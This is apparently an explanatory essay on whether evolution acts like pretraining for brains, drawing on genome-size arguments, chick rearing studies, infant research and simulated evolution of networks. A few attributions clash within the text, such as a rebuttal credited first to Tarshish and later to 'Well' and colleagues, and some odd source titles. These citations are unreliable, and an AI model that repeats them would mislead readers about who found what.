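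Shuvaev and colleagues compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude and still got initial performance close to that of fully trained ones. On complex tasks, but not simple ones, compression also helped the networks adapt to new tasks and datasets. This fits Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck preserves general structure and discards detail.

The experiment shows that a short code can hold a useful ability. It is weaker evidence that natural selection would find such a code, because the researchers used gradient descent, which gets far more detailed feedback than selection does. A compression of several orders of magnitude is also well short of the factor of 600,000 that separates the human genome from a list of the brain's connections. And recognising pictures involves a great deal of regularity, which compresses well, unlike the dates of a thousand battles.

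### Does the genome's size rule out pretraining?

Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model's parameters, and assumes that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up about 6,400 times the capacity of the human genome. So a newborn doesn't carry a stored copy of anything like a language model's parameters. Compression doesn't change this, because much of what those parameters store is arbitrary detail.

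But the argument from evolution requires only that the inheritance save a child a lot of data, not that it contain a stored copy. The size of an inheritance doesn't directly determine how much data it saves.

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every computer program that might explain its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose this learner, which starts with no knowledge of the world, and a child with a human genome both predict the same stream of text. However long the stream is, the learner's total surprise, measured in bits, exceeds the child's by at most about 6.2 billion bits, the capacity of the genome, plus a fixed amount for describing the chemistry that turns DNA into a brain.

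If we ignore that fixed amount, we can say the ideal learner has caught up once its average excess falls to 0.1 bits per token. This would take at most 62 billion tokens, or about 5 billion if only the constrained 8.2 per cent of the genome matters. That is a lot more than a child hears, but the largest openly documented text collections have about 40 trillion tokens. For an ideal learner, the whole human genome could replace less than 0.2 per cent of such a collection.

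This makes a stronger case for Patel's conclusion than his comparison of file sizes, but it doesn't apply to real networks, because Solomonoff's learner would need unlimited computing power. A real network starts at random and searches for a good solution in small steps, and it can need enormous amounts of data to find one that takes very little space to write down. In the proof by Li and colleagues, an instruction of a few lines to reuse the same filter everywhere replaced about 100,000 examples. For limited learners like this, the length of the inherited information doesn't usefully limit how much data it can save.

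A genome could make such savings in several ways:

- **Structure.** Neurons that connect mainly to their neighbours can pick up local patterns, such as edges, without first having to discover which inputs belong together.
- **The learning rule.** A gene that lets a synapse stay ready to change for a few seconds after it was active helps an animal to connect an action with a result that comes slightly later.
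- **Developmental timing.** If the areas that process simple features settle early, later areas can learn from signals that no longer keep changing.
- **Rewards.** An inborn interest in faces makes a baby look at them more often, and so changes which data it gets.

None of these requires much space, and none stores what the ancestors knew. The genome's limited size therefore rules out the idea that people are born with the equivalent of a language model's knowledge, but it leaves open whether evolution, like pretraining, turned a poor learner into a good one.

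The small size of the genome matters more for the claim that networks' need for so much data is no defect. If an inheritance of 64 megabytes or less accounts for most of the difference between people and networks, then networks train on trillions of tokens to make up for a small amount of information that a better method could in principle supply directly. That information wouldn't necessarily be easy to write, since 64 megabytes of plain text is more than a hundred novels and nobody knows which parts matter. But its small size counts against the view that a network has to learn so much from data because evolution's contribution is too large to provide in any other way.

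### Marblestone's case for reward functions

If evolution supplied something short, Patel thinks it was hyperparameters and loss functions. He mentions a podcast interview in which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery. A reward function has the same role as a loss function, but it measures how good an outcome is instead of how large an error is.

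Engineers usually choose a very simple loss function, such as next-token prediction. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many inborn objectives, which differ between areas and change as a child develops. Drawing on work by Byrnes, he divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and an older part with inborn reactions and drives, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem.

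Fear of spiders illustrates how the two could work together. An inborn circuit reacts to small dark things that scuttle, a reaction crude enough for a genome to specify. The learning part of the brain uses everything the person sees and hears to get better at predicting when that reaction will occur. In time, the words "there's a spider on your back" can cause alarm, although no gene contains information about English. The circuit's reactions serve as training labels for the learning part of the brain, which develops a much richer concept of a spider than the circuit encodes.

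This account fits well with the genomic bottleneck. If the inborn objectives amounted to 10,000 lines of computer code with 40 characters each, they would take up 400 kilobytes, less than 1 per cent of the 64 megabytes of the genome under constraint. Marblestone also points to surveys of cell types, which find more varied and specialised cells in the regions that handle drives than in the cortex, as one would expect if much of the genome's information specified rewards and comparatively little specified the learner. But the surveys show only where the genome puts detail, not whether that detail is what makes people learn from so little data. An animal needs elaborate circuits for hunger, sleep and mating however fast it learns.

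Having the right goal also doesn't guarantee efficient learning. Zador's example of a very short rule for building a network is to find the one that plays Go as well as possible. The rule takes almost no space, and winning is exactly the right thing to reward. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned this way, needed many millions of games. Marblestone could reply that a reward given only at the end of a game is a poor one, and that evolved drives are better because they give feedback at every stage, as when a baby enjoys babbling long before anyone understands it.

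Experiments with curiosity give this reply some support. They show that one good drive can make a hard task learnable without making the learner efficient. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from the score rarely starts to improve. DeepMind's Agent57, which was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on that game and on all 56 others in the collection, but it needed far more play than a person does. People also learned far faster than the program that Dubey and colleagues tested, which had a curiosity reward too.

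Perhaps a single drive is too little and the benefit comes from having hundreds that work well together. Byrnes, whose division of the brain Marblestone adopts, however, attributes the brain's efficiency largely to a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He has written at length about the design of reward functions, but mainly because they affect an AI system's goals. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to give an ordinary network a detailed set of human-like rewards, leave its learning rule unchanged, and measure how much less data it needs.

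## What do newborn animals and children inherit?

The size of the genome only limits what a newborn can inherit. To find out what newborns actually inherit, researchers look for skills that appear before an animal could have learned them, or they control everything the animal experiences.

### Walking on the first day

The newborn colt in Zador's argument can't have learned to walk by practising on its feet. Much of the skill comes from circuits in the spinal cord that produce the rhythm of stepping. A cat can step on a moving treadmill even when its spinal cord is cut off from its brain.

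Foals walk sooner after birth than children partly because they are born at a later stage of development. In 2009, Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 species of mammals and found that brain size predicts very well how long after conception an animal first walks. Humans start walking at about the time their brain size predicts. Children are also born with part of the skill, since newborns make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright. But toddlers still practise a great deal, taking about 2,400 steps and falling 17 times an hour in free play.

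More complicated behaviour can be inborn too. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows, some with longer and more complex tunnels. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so the difference must come from something other than the mother's care or example.

Comparing a foal's first steps with the training of a robot that starts from random parameters would be unfair. But a foal's early walking reveals little about how the cortex learns, or about why people need so little data to learn to reason. Walking and digging pose much the same problem in every generation, and they depend heavily on older parts of the brain and the spinal cord. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes points out that rats can still get around reasonably well after surgeons remove the entire cortex. They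 can swim to a platform they see, but he recalls that they fail when it is just under the water and they have to work out its position from distant landmarks.

### Chicks that have seen only one object

In controlled rearing, researchers decide everything a young animal sees. Chicks are good subjects because they can walk and feed themselves without a parent. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test what a chick recognises without training it first.

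For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. Pandey, Lee and colleagues describe the design in detail in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024). For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. Across trials, the chick saw the familiar object from 12 ranges of viewing angles, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object.

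The 35 chicks did well from both the old and the new angles. They recognised their object even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, can be enough for recognition.

But chicks do need suitable experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that saw only line drawings of objects and still performed at chance after more than 100 hours. Chicks also recognise an object poorly if it moved too fast or too jerkily when they first saw it. So they inherit a way of learning to recognise objects rather than a finished ability, and it works with very little variety if the input is of the right kind.

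### Does a transformer need more data than a chick?

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained networks on simulated views from the same chambers. They built copies of the chambers in a video game engine and sent a virtual chick with a camera on its head around them. This gave them 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks.

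They used vision transformers, which apply the network design behind language models to images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns from data how to relate them. Unlike a convolutional network, it isn't built to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Training used no labels. It made the network's internal descriptions of images from the same 0.3 seconds more alike, and those of images from different moments less alike. An object usually stays in view from one moment to the next, so this teaches the network to describe it similarly from different angles.

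All the trained transformers did at least as well as the chicks on the main test, and they improved as the number of training images rose from 1,250 to 80,000. Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems do.

The main test gave the transformers help that the chicks didn't get. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the network's internal descriptions. The classifier learned from labelled images of both objects in 11 of the 12 viewing ranges, and the researchers tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the labels covered only one viewing range. With no labels at any stage, a transformer chose correctly 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent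 for guessing.

It is also hard to say which learner used more data. At ten images a second, 80,000 images equal 2.2 hours of seeing. At that rate, a chick that is awake half the time sees about 3 million images in its first week, or 38 times as many. But the transformers went through their images 100 times, so they processed 8 million, more than the chick. And because the chicks were tested only after a week, the experiment doesn't show how soon they could have passed.

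The result shows that a learner can recognise an object from new angles without inborn knowledge of objects, but not that chicks lack such knowledge. Pandey and colleagues found in 2024 that a network's built-in structure can provide some of this ability. With a classifier trained on labelled examples, an untrained 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1 per cent and an untrained 34-layer one scored 76.1 per cent. Training the networks raised the smaller one's score to 88.9 per cent but improved the larger one's by only about four percentage points.

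The virtual chick also had the useful habit of facing the object while it walked, then stopping and turning its head in all directions. Real chicks get such views through their own behaviour, because they want to be near the object. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested how much these views matter. They trained transformers in a chamber with one object and checked whether the networks then grouped new objects by shape, as chicks do, or by colour. Most sizes of transformer learned to use shape when the virtual chick explored freely. They mostly failed when it kept its head still or jumped from place to place, and also failed when the images were in random order. Convolutional networks learned to use shape in nearly every condition except random order, so their built-in structure made up for the missing views.

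The transformers' success in that experiment also depended on altered training images. In tests with video from cameras on adults' heads, transformers did not learn to use shape unless the researchers randomly changed or removed colours. A simulated retina with colour vision only in a small central area, roughly like the human eye, could replace these colour changes.

So if an animal inherits such an eye, a habit of looking around, and a learning rule that links what it sees from one moment to the next, it has much of what it needs to learn about shape, even without inborn knowledge of particular objects.

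### Objects behind screens

Chicks seem to need less experience to expect that hidden objects still exist. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024), eight chicks spent four days in a virtual room where nothing moved behind anything else. When their object then disappeared behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. Seven of them also succeeded in a harder version, in which a screen covered the object and carried it away.

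In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where hidden objects teleported. Whenever an object went behind one screen, it reappeared from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times, but they still waited near the screen where the object had disappeared, like four chicks raised in a normal world.

The groups were small, but the effect was large and appeared in every chick. The teleporting was perfectly predictable, so a learner that only adapted to its data should have gone to the other screen. The chicks apparently had a strong prior that was wrong in this world.

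Wood and colleagues suggest that activity in the brain before hatching creates this prior, and that learning then slows or stops in the parts of the brain that hold it. Byrnes thinks this is possible but suspects an inborn routine in the brainstem that tracks where something interesting was last seen. If he's right, evolution gave chicks a useful behaviour that may not help them learn anything else. Both explanations fit the results. The expectation also depends partly on experience, since chicks that see objects jump from place to place do worse at finding hidden ones.

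### Practice before the eyes open

Before an animal can see, cells in its retina fire in bursts that spread like ripples. The visual system can learn from these retinal waves. Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth, and in 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that, for a short period before then, the waves tend to move as a scene does when an animal runs forward. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, neurons in a midbrain area that helps control orienting developed abnormal responses to motion.

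Retinal waves let a small genome supply practice data, because they take little information to specify. A simulator can generate endless waves from a few settings, such as how often waves start and how long cells rest after firing. Data made this way can't contain more information about the world than the genome does, because everything else in it is chance. But a learning rule can use it to organise far more connections than the genome has room to list.

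In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves, equivalent to about 4.4 hours at ten images a second. Afterwards, the early layers responded systematically to the angle of a line, later layers grouped objects by shape, and each layer drew on a wider area of the picture than the one before. The untrained transformers had none of these features. Newborn visual systems are organised similarly to the trained ones.

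The researchers present this as evidence that such a structure can develop without genes that instruct development "in any way". That claim is too strong for animals, because genes build the retina that produces the waves and help determine how synapses respond to them. The researchers compared the structure of networks and brains, but didn't measure how much less ordinary visual data a network needs after training on waves. If an animal learns from the waves only what it would otherwise learn in its first few days of sight, they explain little of a difference in data that runs into the thousands.

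### Core knowledge in children

Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist and one of the researchers in the study of hidden objects, argues that children are born with core knowledge, a few separate systems for understanding things such as objects, agents, number and space. The system for objects leads a baby to expect that a solid thing will hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass through another solid thing. In her view, children build later concepts on these systems.

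Pandey and colleagues note that nativists such as Spelke and their empiricist critics both accept inherited priors. Nativists think that some of these priors are about particular subjects, such as number, while empiricists think that the priors are general and that children learn about those subjects from experience.

Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies younger than eight or nine months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Later experiments measured looking time instead and found signs of this understanding within the first few months of life. Babies looked longer when an object seemed to vanish or pass through a barrier, as if this surprised them.

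But by three months, a baby who is awake for nine hours a day has had about 800 hours of experience. At ten images a second, that is nearly 30 million images, which may be enough to learn this. Younger babies also do worse on some tests. When the middle of a moving rod is hidden behind a block, four-month-olds treat the two visible ends as one object, but newborns usually don't. It is also hard to tell whether a baby looks longer because an event is impossible or because it looks new.

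The evidence is better for some kinds of core knowledge than for others:

- **Number.** Newborns about two days old who heard sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes. This leaves very little time for learning, but the ability is rough. Even at six months, babies can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.
- **Space.** Zador reports that rat pups form a map of their surroundings in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make maps is thus largely inborn, but each map is learned.
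- **Agents.** Babies of about six months expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy. Three-month-olds show the same expectation after they have picked up toys themselves with the help of sticky mittens, so their own actions seem to teach them part of it. An experiment in which babies preferred a helpful puppet to an unhelpful one also failed to replicate across 37 laboratories, where about half the babies chose the helper.
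- **Faces.** Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces looked more at hands and didn't develop the usual brain areas for faces.

### What a network learns from a child's camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match words with the video frames they occurred with. In a test with 22 words, it picked the right picture out of four from the same recordings 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet did only about five percentage points better.

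The network was much worse with unfamiliar pictures, and was correct only 34.7 per cent of the time when the objects appeared on plain backgrounds. A two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a new ball in a picture book, but this network often could not.

The same year, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without any words. Across a range of visual tests, the best network performed about 70 per cent as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Other networks could fill in the rough outline or colour of a partly covered object, but did poorly on finer details.

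The recordings used to train these networks covered only a small part of what the child saw. A child is awake for about 8,000 hours in two years, 40 times as long as the recordings. More video might close the gap. Models trained on BabyView, a newer collection of more than 800 hours of video from many children, performed better with more data, which gives this idea some support. But they still performed worse than models trained on carefully selected photographs.

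Recent work has also tried to imitate how children see. A baby's vision is blurred at first and poor at distinguishing colours. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on video that went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, with the frames in their natural order. These networks recognised objects and judged depth better than networks with ordinary training, including when both were trained on video from babies' head cameras. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) examines whether toddlers also benefit from choosing where to look, using networks trained on video of 30 play sessions. A schedule for how eyesight develops and a tendency to look at interesting things are again modest inheritances that could improve the data a child learns from.

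Networks trained on video from children's head cameras show that a child could learn a good deal about how objects look, and what some words mean, from ordinary experience. These results don't refute the theory of core knowledge, because recognising a ball doesn't require knowing that the ball still exists under a blanket. Most of the tests also use labels or a choice between a few pictures, which makes them easier than what children do.

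### Inheritance by domain

The case for inheritance is strongest for movement and the ability to form maps of space. A rough sense of number probably belongs with them, since it appears within days of birth. In these areas, a network that starts from random parameters has to learn what animals largely get from their genes.

Experience seems to be enough to learn to recognise objects, if the learner has a suitable eye, learning rule and way of exploring. Inherited knowledge of objects could still speed up this learning, but there is no good estimate of how much data it would save.

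The evidence is less clear about hidden objects, faces and other people's goals. Chicks seem to have an expectation about hidden objects before they have any experience with them, but it may not be part of how they learn. Human babies have usually had months of experience by the time researchers can test them on these.

None of these experiments tests how children learn grammar and reasoning from so few words. An inborn sense of objects or number might help a child work out what adults are talking about, but nobody has measured how many fewer words the child would need as a result.

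## Do networks shaped by simulated evolution learn from less data?

Researchers can compare artificial networks with and without an evolutionary inheritance, which they can't do with children. They use an outer loop, which plays the role of evolution, to shape one network, start another from random weights, and measure how much training each needs. The savings range from about 2 per cent to a factor of hundreds of thousands, depending mainly on how closely the final task resembles those used in the outer loop.

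### Twenty connections and one right answer

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated animals whose brains have 20 possible connections. Each connection is either present or absent, so there are 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. Only one of them is useful, and an animal with 19 correct connections is no better off than an animal with none. As with Valiant's parities, selection alone therefore cannot favor partial progress.

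Each connection has its own gene, which can fix the connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it to learning. An animal gets up to 1,000 trials. On each one it sets all its learnable connections at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the remaining details. The population has 1,000 animals, and in the first generation a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are learnable. An animal that succeeds on trial *i* has this fitness:

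fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*)/1,000

An animal that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and an animal born with the whole combination has a fitness of 20.

A single wrong gene makes success impossible. The probability that an animal has none is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent, so the first generation contains about three animals that can succeed. On average, each of these has about 13 learnable genes. The table shows how an animal's chance of success depends on its number of learnable genes when all its other genes are right. With ten learnable genes, for example, each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 trials is 1 − (1,023/1,024)<sup>1,000</sup>, or 62 per cent.

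| Learnable genes | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

An animal with nine learnable genes usually succeeds sooner than an animal with ten, so it leaves more offspring. Learning therefore lets selection reward each additional correct gene, even though, as Conor Houghton explains, a partial set would be useless without learning. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. It is ordinary natural selection, because offspring inherit their parents' genes but not the settings their parents learned.

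In the simulation, selection quickly removed the wrong genes, and the animals evolved to learn faster. *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, which is the expected fitness of an animal with nine learnable genes. Such an animal needs 512 trials on average, compared with about 8,000 for an animal with 13 learnable genes.

The population needed 50,000 animals to get this far, while a search without learning would have needed about a million to find the combination by chance. But those 50,000 animals could make up to 50 million guesses between them, so learning reduced the number of animals needed, not the number of guesses. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new animal.

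The animals also need to recognise the right combination when they find it, which requires a simple inborn reward function. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Without it, even an animal with one learnable gene would keep changing that gene's setting after finding the correct one.

### Why some genes stay learnable

Selection did not make all 20 genes correct. Once an animal has only a few learnable genes, it finds the answer almost immediately, and fixing another gene brings little benefit. Going from one learnable gene to none raises fitness by about 0.2 per cent, from 19.96 to 20.

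Harvey showed that this weak selection is only part of the explanation. The first successful animal has nearly 20 times as many offspring as the others, and within about ten generations at least half of the population's genes typically come from it. Its learnable genes spread along with its correct ones. If, by chance, every animal ends up with the learnable version of a gene, the correct version is gone, and without mutation it can't return. Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations each, and in 19 of the runs at least one gene had only its learnable version left.

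At the end of Harvey's runs, between 6 and 20 per cent of genes were still learnable, or roughly one to four per animal. An animal with two learnable genes needs four guesses on average.

This result qualifies Zador's argument that selection should make an ability inborn if it depends on things that stay the same. The right combination never changes in this simulation, yet part of it is still learned in each lifetime because learning that part is so easy. If a baby can learn something within a few hours from experience that every baby has, there may be little selection for being born with it.

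### Was learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if a perfect animal appeared, it would have fewer than one perfect child on average, because mating would break up its combination of genes.

*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) identifies a mistake in this argument. When a perfect animal mates with a random partner, the child is perfect about once in 19 times. The perfect animal has a fitness of 20, so it mates about 20 times and has about 20/19 perfect children on average. Because this is slightly more than one, the combination can spread.

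They then ran the simulation 100 times without learning, starting with half of the genes right and half wrong. In 14 runs, the right combination took over the whole population within 150 generations. Learning made success more reliable but wasn't essential.

Santos and colleagues criticise the claim about how much learning helps evolution. Their criticism doesn't affect the result that evolution helps learning, which is the one the argument from evolution depends on. That result is limited, though, because the simulated animals don't become better at learning in general. Their genes store most of the answer to one problem that stays the same every generation. If the right combination changed each generation, a fixed gene would be wrong as often as right, and selection would favour keeping genes learnable.

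### Evolving the starting weights of a network

Hinton and Nowlan's animals learn by guessing. Researchers soon combined simulated evolution with more realistic learning, and Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, described genes as specifying coarse features of a nervous system that experience then refines. A recent version comes from Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They call their method evolutionary conditioning, and each generation has four steps:

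1. Create a population of networks, each with its own starting weights.
2. Train every network briefly with gradient descent.
3. Measure how well the trained networks perform, and favour the best three as parents.
4. Give each child a parent's starting weights from before the training, with small random changes.

Since children don't inherit the trained weights, a network's practice affects the next generation only through the choice of parents.

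The first task was to keep a pole upright by pushing the platform it stands on, and a perfect score was 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent achieved this, and so did an ordinary genetic algorithm, which selected networks by their performance without practice. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, a network kept the pole upright for 5.3 steps, which was not statistically significantly different from an untrained network's 6.9.

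Midler and Pan Vazquez then gave the networks random situations and compared their decisions to push left or right. The evolved network's decisions matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict. Midler and Pan Vazquez interpret this as latent learning, meaning that evolution had prepared the network without yet making it better at the task. But they used only a second task, not this one, to test whether such networks learn faster.

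In that task, a network learns the properties of plants and animals. For the input "canary" and "can", it should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The networks' error did not fall over 4,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning. But the evolved networks learned much faster when the researchers trained them further with gradient descent. A network without evolution needed 1,597 passes through the data to get more than 99 per cent of the answers right. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148, about one-eleventh as many.

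Each network trains repeatedly on the same facts, so the experiment measures training speed rather than how many different facts a network needs. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, the simulated evolution used 40 million passes to save about 1,450. That would reduce total training only if a great many later networks used the result, much as millions of children share most of their genes.

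Two reviewers for the journal eLife found the question interesting but had serious doubts about the evidence. The first called the computational framework incomplete, because passing on every weight is an unlikely model of inheritance and evolution prepared animals for many tasks rather than one. The second considered the algorithm a rediscovery of an existing method. This reviewer also questioned why 100 passes produced no visible learning during evolution when fewer than 200 were enough afterwards, and suspected that the result depended heavily on the settings.

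The first reviewer also asked how much selection contributed, and proposed a comparison that alternated brief training with random mutation, without selection. Mutation alone might explain the speed-up. The weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, and each weight changes at random by about 0.01 in every generation. Over 4,000 generations, these changes would typically add up to about 0.6 per weight, even if parents were chosen at random. Small networks of this kind often learn faster when they start with larger weights. The second reviewer suggested a compatible explanation, that evolution had merely made the network's internal descriptions of all the items more distinct, which would make them easier to tell apart later.

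The experiment therefore shows that changing the starting weights can speed up learning about tenfold without improving performance at birth, but it doesn't yet show that selection produced the speedup.

### Installing a prior with meta-learning

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested more directly how much data a prior saves. They used meta-learning, or training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones from less data. Each task was to learn a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

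The prior came from a Bayesian model that gives languages with short descriptions a higher probability. To transfer it to a network, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language at random from this model and trained a copy of the network on some of its strings. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a future copy would do better. They repeated this procedure, a practical version of Baxter's outer loop, for 25,000 rounds.

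They tested the resulting network on 56 languages they kept out of this process. To reach a given level of performance, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program that uses the prior explicitly. The network with the installed prior came close to the Bayesian program. It had the same structure and learning procedure as the ordinary network, so the difference between the two networks came entirely from their starting weights.

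For English, the researchers used 8.5 million words that parents spoke to their children. They used perplexity to measure how well the networks predicted the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The network with the prior scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75.

The prior helped more when there was less text. With half of the words, perplexity was 22.7 with the prior and 23.4 for the ordinary network. Doubling the text lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. Judged against that improvement, the prior helped roughly as much as adding 10 to 20 per cent more text at half the data, but only about 2 per cent more at the full amount. The largest improvement came with a much smaller network trained on a thirty-second of the text, where the prior lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

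The prior helped most with the kinds of structure found in the formal languages. One of their building blocks repeats a unit any number of times, as English does in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". The network with the prior did better than the ordinary one in most of the tests with many such repetitions. Its advantage on other grammatical constructions was small or inconsistent. McCoy and Griffiths note that their formal languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096, so the network probably needed a lot of English before the prior became useful.

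They use meta-learning to give a network a chosen bias and see what difference the bias makes. They don't claim that people acquired their priors this way.

### Did the network really learn the rules?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute even the tenfold saving on formal languages. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, they object that the test covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. A network can do well on those by learning common strings without learning the rule.

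Their clearest example is a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network with the prior got a perfect score on the original test. When Well and colleagues tried longer strings, it correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but failed on every longer one. Training on a hundred times as much data raised the limit only to 45 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, so it would succeed at any length.

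McCoy and Griffiths also stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data when they used 10 or 100 strings. Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more passes. The network's error on its training strings kept falling, but its error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of possible strings. A true Bayesian learner would normally avoid this, because its prior keeps counting against complicated explanations however long it processes the data. Well and colleagues conclude that the method gives the network only a favourable starting point, not a prior in that sense.

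A favourable starting point is still an inductive bias, and it can reduce the data a network needs whether or not it amounts to a Bayesian prior. Well and colleagues don't show that an ordinary network would do as well on the longer strings. But the finding suggests that the network may have acquired a useful mechanism, such as an approximate counter, rather than a general preference for simple rules. Such a mechanism would help with similar tasks and do little for others, which fits the weak results on English.

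### Training on patterns and evolving the learning rule

A network can also be prepared without an outer loop. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained language models on about 160 million tokens generated by cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. These patterns contain no words or facts about the world, but later training on language was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as without this step.

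If the same saving applied to the amount of text, a model would need 29 to 38 per cent less of it. The saving is useful and supports the idea behind the work on retinal waves, that a short program can generate helpful practice data. But the effect is modest, since a developer who needed 40 trillion tokens of text would still need at least 25 trillion.

An outer loop can also change how a network learns, instead of where it starts. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained many game-playing programs at once and used their experience to improve the learning rule they all shared. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules on Atari games, and it also worked well in some games that were not used to discover it.

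Finding a rule like this is closer to what Patel and Byrnes think evolution did than finding starting weights. But Oh and colleagues used gradients in their outer loop, so they haven't shown that selection could find such a rule. The resulting programs also still needed far more play than a person does.

### Could networks be better models of evolved minds?

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer argues in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that ordinary networks are poor models of the human mind because engineers didn't build them for that purpose. A biologist wouldn't study a submarine to find out how fish evolved their fins, but she might learn something from a robot fish whose fins could change under evolutionary pressures like those real fish faced.

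Ordinary training starts from random weights and uses a ready-made learning rule. Grimmer objects that this builds in an empiricist view of the mind without testing it against the nativist alternative. So a network's failure to learn grammar from as much text as a child gets wouldn't prove that children have inborn grammar, because the network also lacks every other evolved advantage. Nor would success prove that children learn the same way.

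His remedy is to let an outer loop adjust both the starting weights and the learning rule. If inborn knowledge works best, the outer loop can store it in the weights, and if general learning works best, it can improve the rule. He illustrates this with young birds that must learn to identify predators. Every mistake carries the same risk of death, so the chance of surviving childhood is:

(1 − risk per mistake)<sup>number of mistakes</sup>

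If each mistake carries a 5 per cent risk of death, a bird that makes 10 mistakes has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and a bird that makes 20 has a 36 per cent chance. Selection therefore strongly favours the faster learner, even if both birds end up equally skilled. The predators also change between generations, so genes can't store the answer, as they do in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

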